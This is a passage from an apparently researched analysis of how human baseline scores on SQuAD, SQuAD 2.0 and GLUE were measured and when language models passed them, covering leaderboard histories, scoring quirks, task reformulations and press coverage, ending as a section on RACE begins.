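*What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) suggests that modest pay may also have lowered the human scores. *FQuAD* (2020), which describes a French counterpart of SQuAD, keeps the order of the answers from affecting the human score by treating each of three answers per question as the human attempt in turn and averaging the results. The human attempt still has one reference fewer than a model's answer, and people still lose far more on exact match (EM) than on F1. They scored 92.1 F1 but only 78.4 EM on FQuAD's first test set.

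Estimates of human performance on SQuAD vary with the method used. *NewsQA* (2016), which introduced a similar benchmark built from news articles, reports a human F1 of 80.7 on SQuAD, measured "using a different methodology". This is about ten points lower than the 90.5 that Rajpurkar and colleagues found on their development set.

### Why the leaderboard lists 82.3 and 91.2

Stanford University's leaderboard for SQuAD 1.1 lists human scores of 82.304 EM and 91.221 F1 and cites the 2016 paper for them, but the paper reports 77.0 and 86.8. The two pairs come from different releases of the data. According to a footnote in the paper, all its experiments used version 1.0. The leaderboard already had the higher scores on 4 November 2016, the date of the version that Xiong, Zhong and Socher (2016) copied into a table in *Dynamic Coattention Networks For Question Answering*.

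| Human score | Development EM | Development F1 | Test EM | Test F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 80.3 | 90.5 | 77.0 | 86.8 |
| Version 1.1 | 81.4 | 91.0 | 82.3 | 91.2 |

Rajpurkar and colleagues don't explain the change in either of their SQuAD papers, but the removal of bad questions can't account for it. Version 1.1 has only 83 fewer questions than version 1.0 (107,702, down from 107,785). Even if all 83 came from the test set and the human attempt had failed on every one, removing them would have raised the human EM only from 77.0 to about 77.7.

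A correction to the workers' answers in the test set seems more likely. Rajpurkar and colleagues divided the articles at random, so people should do about equally well on the development and test sets. People scored 3.3 EM points lower on the test set in version 1.0, although the paper's own model scored almost the same on both sets (40.0 and 40.4). The human gap is gone in version 1.1. Rajpurkar and colleagues also mention that another group's neural model scored similarly on the two versions, which suggests that the change affected the human score much more than the models' scores.

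Because of the revision, models passed the human baseline most of a year later than they otherwise would have. An ensemble from the Allen Institute for AI, with 81.003 EM and 87.432 F1, would have passed the first paper's human figures on both metrics on 17 November 2017, though the comparison is rough because the model was tested on version 1.1. The earliest leaderboard entry above the human F1 of 80.7 given in *NewsQA* dates from January 2017. Three months later, *CS224n Competition on The Stanford Question Answering Dataset with CodaLab* (Rajpurkar, Koo and Liang, 2017) still described human-level performance as an open challenge, which it was by the leaderboard's figures.

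### Past exact match in January 2018, past F1 in September

These are the main steps on the SQuAD 1.1 leaderboard.

| Date | Entry | Type | EM | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| | Human score | | 82.304 | 91.221 |
| 17 Dec 2017 | r-net (Microsoft) | Ensemble | 82.136 | 88.126 |
| 3 Jan 2018 | r-net+ (Microsoft) | Ensemble | 82.650 | 88.493 |
| 5 Jan 2018 | SLQA+ (Alibaba) | Ensemble | 82.440 | 88.607 |
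| 9 May 2018 | MARS (Yuanfudao) | Single | 82.587 | 88.880 |
| 9 Sep 2018 | nlnet (Microsoft) | Ensemble | 85.356 | 91.202 |
| 26 Sep 2018 | nlnet (Microsoft) | Ensemble | 85.954 | 91.677 |
| 5 Oct 2018 | BERT (Google) | Single | 85.083 | 91.835 |
| 5 Oct 2018 | BERT (Google) | Ensemble | 87.433 | 93.160 |
| 21 May 2019 | XLNet (Google and Carnegie Mellon) | Single | 89.898 | 95.080 |
| 24 Jul 2021 | ANNA (LG) | Single | 90.622 | 95.719 |

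In January 2018 two ensembles, r-net+ and SLQA+, scored above the human baseline on exact match (EM) but more than two and a half points below it on F1, because their inexact answers earned less partial credit. The human answers failed to match a reference exactly on 17.7% of the questions, and partial credit on those questions made the human F1 8.9 points higher than the EM. An inexact human answer therefore earned about half marks on average, compared with 34% for r-net+ and 35% for SLQA+. Inexact human answers were often right but began or ended in a different place, whereas inexact model answers were more often a different piece of text entirely.

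The breakdown by answer type fits this. On the version 1.0 development set, human F1 was 95.4 for people's names and 82.4 for verb phrases, which usually have less obvious boundaries. Because exact match penalizes differences in highlighting so heavily, F1 is the better measure for dating when models caught up, though it still has the weaknesses of scoring one hurried worker.

On 26 September 2018, a new version of Microsoft's nlnet ensemble became the first model to pass both human figures. The 9 September version had fallen short by 0.019 F1 points, the equivalent of about two correct answers. BERT is often credited with being first, but it arrived on 5 October. It was the first single model to pass both figures. The previous best single model on the leaderboard, also called nlnet, had an F1 of 90.133.

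*The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) also uses F1 and gives September 2018, 25 months after the leaderboard's first entries. (It wrongly describes the human test as multiple choice. The workers highlighted spans, as the models do.)

Models' margin over people grew quickly after BERT. In July 2019 a team from Facebook and the University of Washington entered a better-tuned BERT-large that scored 93.294 F1 as a single model, slightly above Google's BERT ensemble. XLNet had already reached 95.080 F1 by then, and its inexact answers earned about half credit, as people's did. Declerck and colleagues put the models' final lead over people at 8.3 EM points. The lead in F1 is 4.5 points, so nearly half of the EM lead disappears when partly matching answers receive credit.

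### What the newspapers reported

News outlets reported in January 2018 that models had beaten humans at reading, when the models were ahead only on exact match. Bloomberg's 15 January story, which *Fortune* carried, was titled *Computer AI Can Now Read Better Than You Do* (2018). Alibaba's news site announced that the company's model had topped humans in reading comprehension, and CNN reported that a machine had outperformed people on such a test for the first time.

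Some details in the press coverage don't match the dataset or the leaderboard. Bloomberg reported that the model answered more than 100,000 questions, but that is the size of the whole dataset, most of which is training material. The test has 9,533. Lee (2018), in *Microsoft, Alibaba AI programs beat humans in a Stanford reading test*, credited Alibaba with the first win and wrote that Microsoft's score became final a day later, while the leaderboard dates Microsoft's entry two days before Alibaba's. Both could be right if the leaderboard uses submission dates. Alibaba's own paper, *Multi-granularity hierarchical attention fusion networks for reading comprehension and question answering* (2018), is more careful than the press and says only that its researchers were "among the first" to pass human EM.

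The scores in these stories, 82.44 for Alibaba and 82.304 for humans, are EM scores, and they differ by 13 questions. Microsoft's lead was 33 questions. On a test of this size, a different random sample of questions would typically move a score near 82% by about 0.4 points, which is more than either margin. Both winning entries were ensembles. Alibaba's best single model scored 79.2 at the time, three points below the human score.

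Researchers objected mainly to the word "read". In a post that The Next Web reproduced, Gary Marcus, a psychologist and frequent critic of claims about AI, wrote that the test shows machines can highlight relevant passages, not that they understand them. The Verge reported that Percy Liang, one of SQuAD's creators, compared the systems to a student who does well on tests without knowing the subject. Yoav Goldberg of Bar-Ilan University told The Verge that the human score was meant to check the quality of the dataset, "not the humans' abilities", and blamed the media and public relations for treating it as more than that.

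Goldberg is right that the human score is a weak baseline, because a worker with 24 seconds per question and no reason to care exactly where a highlighted answer starts and ends is a poor stand-in for a competent reader. But the comparison between models and humans didn't start with the press. Stanford's leaderboard lists "Human Performance" above all the models, and Pranav Rajpurkar told reporters that the goal "has always been to get to human-level performance", though he added that there was still a big jump to real reading.

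Stephen Merity, then a researcher at Salesforce, made the most specific criticism. Valley News reported that he called the result an amazing achievement but considered the label "superhuman" madness, because a SQuAD model cannot indicate that the paragraph doesn't contain the answer: "It'll always spit you back something." SQuAD 2.0 targeted this weakness a few months later.

### Writing questions that have no answer

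Rajpurkar and colleagues wrote in 2018 that systems passing human exact match were still far from understanding language. They required each new unanswerable question to be about the paragraph's topic, so that a model couldn't spot it by checking whether it shared words with the paragraph. The paragraph also had to contain a plausible wrong answer. Otherwise a model could spot an unanswerable question by noticing, for example, that it asked for a company when the paragraph named none.

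Programs that generate such questions automatically tend to fail one of these requirements, so Rajpurkar and colleagues hired crowdworkers again. Each worker got an entire SQuAD 1.1 article and wrote up to five unanswerable questions per paragraph, with the existing answerable questions on screen as models. The researchers suggested spending seven minutes on each paragraph and paid $10.50 an hour. If a worker wrote 25 or fewer questions on an article, they discarded those questions, reasoning that people who gave up early had not understood the task.

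They then read 100 of the finished questions from the development set and sorted them by how the question departs from the text.

| Type | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped name, number or date | 21% | The text gives a sea-level projection from the Third Assessment Report, and the question asks for the one in the fourth. |
| Opposite | 20% | The dinosaurs' extinction let the rainforest spread, and the question asks whose extinction made it decline. |
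| Incompatible with the text | 15% | A broadcaster waived a charge for some subscribers, and the question asks what it gave away unconditionally. |
| Negation | 9% | Hospital pharmacies outsource risky preparations, and the question asks what they have never outsourced. |
| Impossible condition | 4% | An army left a city and later retreated to it, and the question asks after which battle it left for good. |
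| Not stated | 24% | The text names the bacterium behind the Black Death, and the question asks who discovered it. |
| Has an answer after all | 7% | |

Many of these questions differ from an answerable one by a single word, which makes them hard for a system that works by association. Rajpurkar and colleagues trained the same model on three kinds of unanswerable question. It scored 89.6 F1 on questions that a program had made by altering names, numbers and adjectives in existing ones, 83.0 on real questions moved to another paragraph of the same article, and 67.6 on the unanswerable questions that people had written.

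DocQA + ELMo was the best of the three systems tested in the 2018 SQuAD 2.0 paper. On SQuAD 1.1, its F1 was 85.8, which is 5.4 points below the human score. On the SQuAD 2.0 test set, its F1 was 66.3, which is 23.2 points below the human score and only 17.4 points above the 48.9 that a system would get by always abstaining.

A third of the training questions in SQuAD 2.0 are unanswerable, compared with about half of the test questions, because the researchers removed development and test articles that had no unanswerable questions. This difference may be why tuning the abstention threshold on the development set, as Devlin and colleagues later did for BERT, worked slightly better than taking each model's most likely response.

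### Scoring people by vote

To measure human performance on SQuAD 2.0, Rajpurkar and colleagues hired a new group of workers to answer every question in the development and test sets. Each worker went through an entire article, with answerable and unanswerable questions shuffled together. For each question, they either highlighted an answer or marked it as unanswerable. The researchers told them to expect both kinds of question in every paragraph. The suggested time was one minute per question, two and a half times as long as in 2016, and the pay was $10.50 an hour.

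The human answer to each SQuAD 2.0 question was chosen by majority vote over about 4.8 answers. Ties went to answering over abstaining, and to shorter answers over longer ones. For example, if two people mark a question unanswerable and two highlight "Bald Eagle Protection Act", the highlighted phrase becomes the human answer. If the question has no answer, the group scores 0, although half of its members were right. On an answerable question the same rule helps. The paper doesn't report how many ties there were, so the net effect is unknown.

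The resulting human score on the SQuAD 2.0 leaderboard is 86.831 EM and 89.452 F1. Human EM is 4.5 points higher than on SQuAD 1.1, although SQuAD 2.0 was much harder for models. Part of the reason is that nearly half the questions have no answer, and a correct abstention always counts as an exact match, with no span boundaries to get wrong. The vote probably helped as well, because it tends to select the most popular way to highlight an answer, which is also the most likely to match a reference. The gap between human F1 and EM shrank from 8.9 points on SQuAD 1.1 to 2.6. If all of that gap comes from the 4,530 answerable questions, it is about 5.1 points on those questions, still well below 8.9.

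Label errors, by contrast, lower the human score. If 7% of the "unanswerable" test questions have an answer, as in the sample of 100, then about 300 questions (3.4% of the test) are mislabeled, and anyone who answers them correctly scores 0 on them. These errors could account for up to a third of the 10.5 F1 points that people lost. They would also limit a perfect reader to an F1 of about 96.6, though with a sample of only 100, the real limit could be anywhere from about 93 to 98.

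### From 66.3 to 93.2

| Date | Entry | Type | EM | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| | Human score | | 86.831 | 89.452 |
| 30 May 2018 | BiDAF + Self Attention + ELMo (the paper's DocQA + ELMo) | Single | 63.372 | 66.251 |
| 13 Sep 2018 | nlnet (Microsoft) | Single | 74.272 | 77.052 |
| 8 Nov 2018 | BERT (Google) | Single | 80.005 | 83.061 |
| 5 Mar 2019 | BERT + N-Gram Masking + Synthetic Self-Training (Google) | Ensemble | 86.673 | 89.147 |
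| 20 Mar 2019 | BERT + DAE + AoA (HIT and iFLYTEK) | Ensemble | 87.147 | 89.474 |
| 21 May 2019 | XLNet (Google and Carnegie Mellon) | Single | 86.346 | 89.133 |
| 20 Jul 2019 | RoBERTa (Facebook) | Single | 86.820 | 89.795 |
| 26 Jul 2019 | UPM (anonymous) | Single | 87.193 | 89.934 |
| 16 Sep 2019 | ALBERT (Google and TTIC) | Single | 88.107 | 90.902 |
| 18 Sep 2019 | ALBERT (Google and TTIC) | Ensemble | 89.731 | 92.215 |
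| 6 Apr 2020 | SA-Net on Albert (Qianxin) | Ensemble | 90.724 | 93.011 |
| 4 Jun 2021 | IE-Net (Ricoh) | Ensemble | 90.939 | 93.214 |

Models closed nearly half of the original gap before BERT. The nlnet system that Microsoft entered in September 2018 scored 10.8 F1 points above the first baseline, and BERT added another six. Alibaba's entries show BERT's own contribution most clearly. Its SLQA+ model, which had made the January headlines, scored 74.434 F1 in August, and a version combined with BERT scored 80.209 in November.

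BERT alone was 6.4 points short of the human score, and for the next four months teams built on it. Google generated extra training questions automatically and hid runs of several words, instead of single words, during pre-training. Other teams added a "verifier", a component that checks whether the paragraph supports the proposed answer. On 20 March 2019 an ensemble from a joint laboratory of the Harbin Institute of Technology (HIT) and the speech-technology company iFLYTEK passed the human scores on both exact match and F1. It led by 28 questions on exact match and by 0.022 points on F1, equivalent to about two questions.

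Models passed the human baseline on SQuAD 2.0 ten months after its release. They passed human exact match (EM) and F1 on the same day, whereas on SQuAD 1.1 they passed human F1 almost nine months after human EM. The two came together on SQuAD 2.0 because partial credit no longer raised human F1 as far above human EM.

Single models took four months longer. The same laboratory's single model scored 88.621 F1 in March, 0.8 points below the human score, and XLNet came within 0.3 points in May. On 20 July, RoBERTa became the first single model to exceed human F1, but its exact match (EM) score was 0.011 points below the human one, a difference of one question out of the 8,862 in the test. Six days later, an anonymous entry called UPM became the first single model to beat the human baseline on both metrics. On 4 August, Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the company CloudWalk entered the first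 such model with a published paper, a version of XLNet with a verifier, which scored 90.071 F1.

The scores near the human baseline in the spring and summer of 2019 are too close to show that any one system, or a group of five people, was better than another. In September, ALBERT clearly passed the human score, by 1.5 F1 points with a single model and 2.8 with an ensemble. A new XLNet entry in November scored 90.689, up from 89.133. Yang and colleagues got a similar gain on the development set by retraining XLNet with RoBERTa's settings. Better training also improved BERT. In July 2019, a team from Facebook and the University of Washington entered the original BERT-large, which scored 83.266, and a better-trained version, which scored 86.594, a gain of about half the distance from BERT to the human score.

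Most of the top entries after that were ensembles built on ALBERT or ELECTRA. The top F1 score rose by 3.5 points between March 2019 and April 2020, but by only 0.2 points in the following 14 months. IE-Net, from the Japanese electronics company Ricoh, took first place in June 2021, beating the human baseline by 4.1 EM points and 3.8 F1 points. The best single model, from the Chinese company Yitu, scored 0.7 F1 points lower than IE-Net.

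## GLUE: the crowdworker score of 87.1 and how it was passed

GLUE launched in 2018 without a human score for its nine main tasks. Wang and colleagues had tested people only on the benchmark's small diagnostic set, where six language-technology researchers labeled 50 sentence pairs. Nangia and Bowman then measured human performance on the main tasks, and their average of 87.1 was on the public leaderboard by February 2019. They reported that the best model scored 83.9 as of 24 May 2019. Thirteen days later, a Microsoft entry scored 87.6.

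Most of that jump came from WNLI, a pronoun task with 146 test questions. On QQP, the task built from Quora questions, models already scored higher than people before anyone measured human performance. The date models passed the human average depends heavily on these two tasks.

### Twenty practice examples and a majority vote

Earlier researchers had measured human performance on some of the GLUE tasks, but in very different ways. Nangia and Bowman wanted one method for all nine. They hired workers through Hybrid, a platform similar to Amazon's Mechanical Turk, and used the same procedure for each task:

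1. Workers read a short set of instructions. For CoLA, the instructions asked whether a sentence sounded fluent and came from a native speaker of English.
2. They practised on 20 random examples from the development set, five to a page, with a button that revealed the correct labels.
3. Anyone who got less than 65% right in practice could not continue.
4. The remaining workers labelled a random sample of 500 test items. For WNLI they labelled 145, nearly the whole test set.
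5. Five different workers labelled each item, and the majority vote became the human answer. For STS-B, where the answer is a similarity rating, it was the average of the five ratings.

About 2% of the MNLI items ended in a tie, which went to the label more common in the development set. Pay averaged $7.60 an hour for practice and $17 for the main task, well above what SQuAD's workers earned.

Nangia and Bowman called the result conservative because they expected people with more training to do better. They deliberately set the 65% threshold low, and workers could also get past it by revealing the labels and then changing their answers. CoLA offers some support for their view. In an earlier study, a majority vote of five linguistics PhD students scored 71.3 on 200 sentences, 4.9 points more than the crowdworkers.

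The majority vote, by contrast, raises the score. An earlier study found that individual crowdworkers averaged 92.1% on the public collection of pronoun questions that WNLI resembles, while the five-person vote on WNLI scored 95.9. The questions were not the same, so the vote may not explain the whole difference. Still, 87.1 is probably higher than one untrained person would score, though lower than trained people could.

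### Where the 6.6-point gap came from

The table compares people with BERT-large. For tasks with two metrics, the difference is between the averages of the two metrics. MNLI has two test sets, one from the same kinds of sources as its training data and one from different sources. The last column shows how much each task adds to the gap between the overall scores, calculated by dividing the task's difference by nine.

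| Task | People | BERT | Difference | Effect on the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | 66.4 | 60.5 | +5.9 | +0.7 |
| SST-2 | 97.8 | 94.9 | +2.9 | +0.3 |
| MRPC (accuracy / F1) | 80.8 / 86.3 | 85.4 / 89.3 | −3.8 | −0.4 |
| STS-B (Pearson / Spearman) | 92.7 / 92.6 | 87.6 / 86.5 | +5.6 | +0.6 |
| QQP (accuracy / F1) | 80.4 / 59.5 | 89.3 / 72.1 | −10.8 | −1.2 |
| MNLI (same / different sources) | 92.0 / 92.8 | 86.7 / 85.9 | +6.1 | +0.7 |
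| QNLI | 91.2 | 92.7 | −1.5 | −0.2 |
| RTE | 93.6 | 70.1 | +23.5 | +2.6 |
| WNLI | 95.9 | 65.1 | +30.8 | +3.4 |

The nine human scores add up to 783.45 and BERT's to 724.7. Dividing by nine gives 87.05 and 80.52, which match the published 87.1 and 80.5. (The published gap of 6.6 comes from subtracting the rounded averages. Without rounding it is 6.5.)

WNLI alone accounts for 3.4 points, more than half of the gap, and RTE accounts for another 2.6. The other seven tasks together add only half a point to people's lead in the average score, because people do better on some and worse on others.

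WNLI and RTE have the smallest training sets in GLUE, with 634 and 2,500 examples. RTE tests the same skill as MNLI, which has 393,000 examples. People did about equally well on both, but BERT scored 16 points lower on RTE than on MNLI. Most of the gap between BERT and people in early 2019 came from tasks with little training data.

### Why people lost on QQP and MRPC

Judging whether two Quora questions are equivalent is harder than it sounds, because the correct answer depends on Quora's own criterion for equivalence. The development set examples that Nangia and Bowman print show how hard that criterion is to infer.

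| What the two questions ask | Label |
|---|---|
| How to prepare for a job interview / for a first job interview | Equivalent |
| Affordable resorts in Goa / affordable and safe beach resorts in Goa | Equivalent |
| Countries with free education for Indian students / European countries with mostly free university education for them | Not equivalent |
| How long a 10,000 mAh power bank takes to charge / a 13,000 mAh one | Not equivalent |

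In each of the first three pairs, one question is a narrower version of the other, but only two of the pairs are labeled equivalent. Nangia and Bowman didn't have the dataset's guidelines, and they found it hard to write short instructions that matched its labels. Their workers had to guess the rule from 20 examples, while BERT could learn it from 364,000.

The human F1 of 59.5 on QQP also makes human performance look worse than it was. BERT's accuracy and F1 on the same task together imply that at most a quarter of the test pairs are equivalent, compared with 37% of the training pairs. When equivalent pairs are that rare, wrong answers lower F1 much more than they lower accuracy.

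The best system from GLUE's launch already scored 84.7 for accuracy and 64.8 for F1 on QQP, according to the February 2019 leaderboard reproduced in *Multi-Task Deep Neural Networks for Natural Language Understanding* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2019). Both scores are more than four points above the human scores. That system predates BERT and was far behind people on most of the other tasks, so its lead on QQP reflects the labels more than reading ability.

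To test whether vague instructions were the cause, Nangia and Bowman looked only at the items on which all five workers agreed. Dropping the rest removes items that the instructions don't settle as well as items that are hard. People should gain from losing both kinds, but BERT should gain only from losing the hard ones, because it had learned the labelling rules from its training data.

On these items, people averaged 93.7 and BERT 83.5. The changes on MRPC and QQP fit the explanation. On MRPC, the human average of accuracy and F1 rose from 83.6 to 91.9, overtaking BERT's, which rose from 87.4 to 90.8. On QQP, the human score rose from 70.0 to 81.8 and BERT's from 80.7 to 85.3, which cut BERT's lead from 10.7 points to 3.5.

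The overall gap of 10.2 points is weaker evidence, because choosing items by human agreement favours people by keeping the questions on which they were most certain. BERT's entry answered "does not follow" to every WNLI pair, and its WNLI score dropped from 65.1 to 59.3 only because that label is rarer among the items with full agreement. That drop accounts for about 0.6 of the 3.6 points by which the gap widened.

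In the lecture slides *Evaluating Recent Progress Toward General-Purpose Language Understanding Models*, Bowman (2020) raised the related worry that some items in popular datasets are subjective, and that models are probably better than people at predicting the most common human answer.

### BERT with 500 training examples

Nangia and Bowman also reduced BERT's advantage by fine-tuning it on at most 5,000, 1,000 or 500 examples per task. The MNLI column shows results on the test set drawn from the same sources as the training data.

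| | Average | MNLI | QQP (accuracy / F1) | MRPC (accuracy / F1) | QNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, 20 practice examples | 87.1 | 92.0 | 80.4 / 59.5 | 80.8 / 86.3 | 91.2 |
| BERT, all examples | 80.5 | 86.7 | 89.3 / 72.1 | 85.4 / 89.3 | 92.7 |
| BERT, 5,000 | 75.8 | 76.4 | 82.2 / 61.0 | 85.4 / 89.3 | 89.2 |
| BERT, 1,000 | 70.7 | 66.5 | 77.8 / 55.8 | 78.5 / 84.3 | 86.6 |
| BERT, 500 | 68.5 | 61.8 | 75.4 / 51.2 | 74.0 / 80.7 | 85.7 |

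With 500 training examples, BERT averaged 68.5, below the 70.0 that the best system at GLUE's launch had reached with all the data. It needed between 1,000 and 5,000 examples to beat the human score on QQP. Its score dropped much less on QNLI than on MNLI, possibly because QNLI's sentences come from Wikipedia, which was part of BERT's pre-training data.

The comparison is still uneven. The workers had written instructions, while BERT had to learn both what the task was and how to do it from labelled examples alone. The result also applies to only one way of fine-tuning BERT. Microsoft's MT-DNN started from the same pre-trained BERT and had no more RTE training data, but it trained on MNLI and the other tasks at the same time. It scored 81.4 on RTE, compared with BERT's 70.1.

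### What was odd about WNLI

WNLI comes from the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test of pronouns that are easy for people to resolve but hard to resolve from grammar alone. In the best-known example, city councilmen refuse demonstrators a permit because "they" feared violence. Replacing "feared" with "advocated" makes "they" refer to the demonstrators. To fit GLUE's format, Wang and colleagues replaced the pronoun with one of the possible nouns and asked whether the resulting sentence follows from the original.

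Because of the conversion, the same original sentence can appear with one noun in the training set and another in the development set, usually with opposite labels. A model that memorizes the training sentences, which is easy with only 634 pairs, therefore gets the matching development examples wrong. Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues note in *SuperGLUE* (2019), the paper on GLUE's successor, that such a model could score far below chance. The labels are also split evenly in the training set, while 65% of those in the test set are "does not follow".

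Most teams gave up on the task. Devlin and colleagues submitted the majority label for every pair, which gave BERT its score of 65.1. OpenAI's GPT scored 53.4, which made its GLUE average 1.3 points lower than if it had always given the majority label.

Nangia and Bowman objected to the common view that WNLI must be broken. Their workers agreed with the reference answers on 95.9% of the items, one of the highest human scores in GLUE, so people can clearly answer the questions. Nangia and Bowman attributed the models' failure to a weakness of neural networks, which do badly when there are few examples and no simple cues. The development set is misleading, but later results support their main point, because models learned to solve the test questions once researchers changed the training.

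### Turning WNLI back into a choice between nouns

In May 2019, *A Surprisingly Robust Trick for the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Creţu and colleagues, 2019) presented the first system to beat the majority label. The system reverses GLUE's conversion of the schemas into sentence pairs. The second sentence in each pair is a piece of the first with the pronoun replaced, so matching the two reveals the pronoun and one candidate noun. The other nouns in the first sentence become the alternatives. The program then masks the pronoun and BERT predicts which noun fits best, just as it predicted masked words in pre-training.

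They fine-tuned BERT with a loss that compares the right noun, c₁, with a wrong one, c₂, in a sentence s:

L = −log P(c₁ | s) + α · max(0, log P(c₂ | s) − log P(c₁ | s) + β)

The first term rewards a high probability for the right noun. The second adds a penalty unless the right noun beats the wrong one by a margin β. With their settings of α = 20 and β = 0.2, a model that gives the right noun a probability of 0.03 and the wrong one 0.02 gets no penalty. If the two probabilities are swapped, the penalty is about 12.

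With the new format alone, BERT scored 65.8, only one question better than always choosing the majority label. Fine-tuning on an existing set of 1,322 similar but easier pronoun sentences raised the score to 71.9. It reached 74.7 when BERT first trained on 2.4 million sentences that a program had made from Wikipedia by masking repeated nouns. Kocijan and colleagues didn't use WNLI's own training set at all, because of the overlapping sentences.

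In *A Hybrid Neural Network Model for Commonsense Reasoning* (2019), He, Liu and colleagues at Microsoft averaged the masked-word method's score with that of a second component, which measures how similar the pronoun's vector is to each candidate's. One of the WNLI sentences they converted is "The cookstove was warming the kitchen, and the lamplight made it seem even warmer." GLUE requires a separate yes or no on whether "it" refers to the cookstove, the kitchen or the lamplight. Their system ranks the three and answers yes only for the top one. In their development tests, ranking scored 77.1, compared with 74.6 for separate decisions.

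The hybrid model scored 83.6 on the WNLI test set, or 122 correct answers out of 146. He and colleagues then took a majority vote over the model's predictions from six points late in training, which raised the score to 89.0, or 130 correct answers.

It isn't clear how much common sense this required. In one example, a tree crashes through a roof and the speaker has to get "it" repaired. He et al. attribute the masked-word component's correct answer to "the roof repaired" being more common than "the tree repaired" in the pre-training text. *A Review of Winograd Schema Challenge Datasets and Approaches* (2020) concludes that the successful systems had shown that they could resolve pronouns in short passages, but not that they had common sense.

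According to *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022), researchers commonly used the GLUE task WNLI only after Kocijan and colleagues published their reformulation. *Efficient Distributed Optimization under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2025) still leaves WNLI out when testing training methods on GLUE because of the task's development set, and describes this as standard practice.

### From 70.0 to 90.8

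These are the main steps on the leaderboard. Each date is when a source recorded the score, so some entries may be slightly older.

| Date | Entry | GLUE score |
|---|---|---|
| | People | 87.1 |
| 2018, launch | LSTM network with ELMo | 70.0 |
| 2018 | GPT (OpenAI) | 72.8 |
| October 2018 | BERT-large (Google) | 80.5 |
| 25 February 2019 | MT-DNN (Microsoft) | 82.7 |
| April 2019 | MT-DNN, distilled | 83.7 |
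| 24 May 2019 | MT-DNN ("BigBird") | 83.9 |
| 6 June 2019 | MT-DNN, ensemble | 87.6 |
| Early July 2019 | XLNet, ensemble | 88.4 |
| 25 July 2019 | RoBERTa, ensemble | 88.5 |
| September 2019 | Adv-RoBERTa, ensemble | 88.8 |
| September 2019 | ALBERT, ensemble | 89.4 |
| January 2021 | DeBERTa (Microsoft) | 90.8 |

Nangia and Bowman call MT-DNN "BigBird", after the *Sesame Street* character, in keeping with BERT and ELMo. Google's later BigBird model is unrelated.

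MT-DNN starts from BERT-large and trains on all nine GLUE tasks at once, with shared layers and a separate output layer for each task. This brought the average to 81.7, and fine-tuning on each task alone then raised it to 82.7. The next version used distillation, in which a model learns from the predictions of other trained models as well as from the labels. NVIDIA (2019) reported that this version scored 83.7 as a single model. *Improving Multi-Task Deep Neural Networks via Knowledge Distillation for Natural Language Understanding* (2019) credits the whole gain to distillation, since the network, its starting point and the datasets stayed the same.

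Microsoft (2019) announced that the ensemble had passed the human average on 6 June and attributed the improvement mainly to the new WNLI method. Synced's *Microsoft MT-DNN Surpasses Human Baselines on GLUE Benchmark Score* (2019) misprinted the human score as 85.1, which makes the lead look like 2.5 points instead of 0.5.

The rise from 65.1 to 89.0 on WNLI added 2.7 points to the GLUE average, so without it the ensemble would have scored about 84.9. The ensemble's lead of half a point over the human score equals about seven WNLI questions. The six-way vote on WNLI had added eight correct answers, and without it MT-DNN would have scored about 87.0, level with the human score. The human average is also an estimate from samples of 500 items or fewer, and by a rough calculation a different sample would typically change it by about half a point.

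Leaving out either of the two unusual tasks changes the date when models reached the human average. Without WNLI, people average 85.9, and MT-DNN had already matched them in April with about 86.0, two months before the announcement. Without QQP, where unclear label rules lower the human score, people average 89.2, and the June ensemble would still have been behind with roughly 88.4.

Top teams also changed the format of QNLI, which asks whether a given sentence contains the answer to a question. They compared several candidate sentences for the same question and marked the best one as containing the answer, instead of judging each sentence separately. In the RoBERTa paper, Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the task much easier and that the results are not directly comparable with BERT's. RoBERTa scored 94.7 on the development set with separate judgements and 98.9 on the test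 set with ranking. If the two sets are about equally hard, ranking added nearly half a point to RoBERTa's GLUE average, a third of its lead over the crowdworkers. The crowdworkers judged a random sample of separate question-sentence pairs, so they could not compare candidates in this way.

By autumn these methods were routine. *FreeLB* (2019), which describes another way of fine-tuning RoBERTa, says that high scores on WNLI and QNLI require "additional tricks" and uses the same ones as the RoBERTa team.

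### The tasks on which people were still ahead

When MT-DNN passed the human average, it scored higher than people on four tasks and lower on five. The table gives one score per task: accuracy for QQP, F1 for MRPC, Pearson correlation for STS-B and the same-source test result for MNLI.

| Task | People | MT-DNN (June 2019) | RoBERTa (July 2019) | XLNet (October 2019) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | 66.4 | 68.4 | 67.8 | 70.2 |
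| MRPC | 86.3 | 92.7 | 92.3 | 92.9 |
| QQP | 80.4 | 89.9 | 90.2 | 90.4 |
| QNLI | 91.2 | 96.0 | 98.9 | 99.0 |
| STS-B | 92.7 | 91.1 | 92.2 | 93.0 |
| SST-2 | 97.8 | 96.5 | 96.7 | 97.1 |
| MNLI | 92.0 | 87.9 | 90.8 | 90.9 |
| RTE | 93.6 | 86.3 | 88.2 | 88.5 |
| WNLI | 95.9 | 89.0 | 89.0 | 92.5 |

People still scored higher than models on all three tasks that involve judging whether one sentence follows from another, and models passed the human average by scoring higher on other tasks. Even the MNLI and RTE scores may overstate the models' ability, since inference datasets contain shortcuts that tests such as HANS were built to expose. The models' win on CoLA is also doubtful, because linguistics students scored 71.3, higher than any model in the table.

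The leading models also did much worse than people on GLUE's diagnostic set, which contains handwritten sentence pairs that test phenomena such as negation and quantifiers. Its metric extends the Matthews correlation to three labels. Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues reported that the researchers who took it in 2018 averaged 0.80, while the best result in mid-2019 was 0.42. They concluded that GLUE was no longer a suitable measure of progress and released SuperGLUE as a harder successor.

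By the end of October 2019, Yang and colleagues had an XLNet ensemble that also outscored people on STS-B but still trailed them on four tasks. Progress on the GLUE average then slowed. The average had risen by 1.8 points between June and September 2019, to the 89.4 that Lan and colleagues reported for ALBERT. It took another 16 months to rise 1.4 more, to the 90.8 scored by DeBERTa, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, according to a Microsoft announcement that Gilbane republished.

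## RACE: crowdworkers at 73.3, a ceiling of 94.5, and models in between

The SQuAD and GLUE leaderboards each list a single human result, so we can date when a model passed it. RACE has two human figures. Crowdworkers scored 73.3%, while the researchers who built the benchmark estimated that a careful person could reach 94.5%. Models had passed the lower figure by June 2019 and were still short of the higher one at the end of 2020. The 94.5% estimate is probably too high, because almost a fifth of the questions may have no single correct answer.

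### From 519,878 exam questions to 97,687

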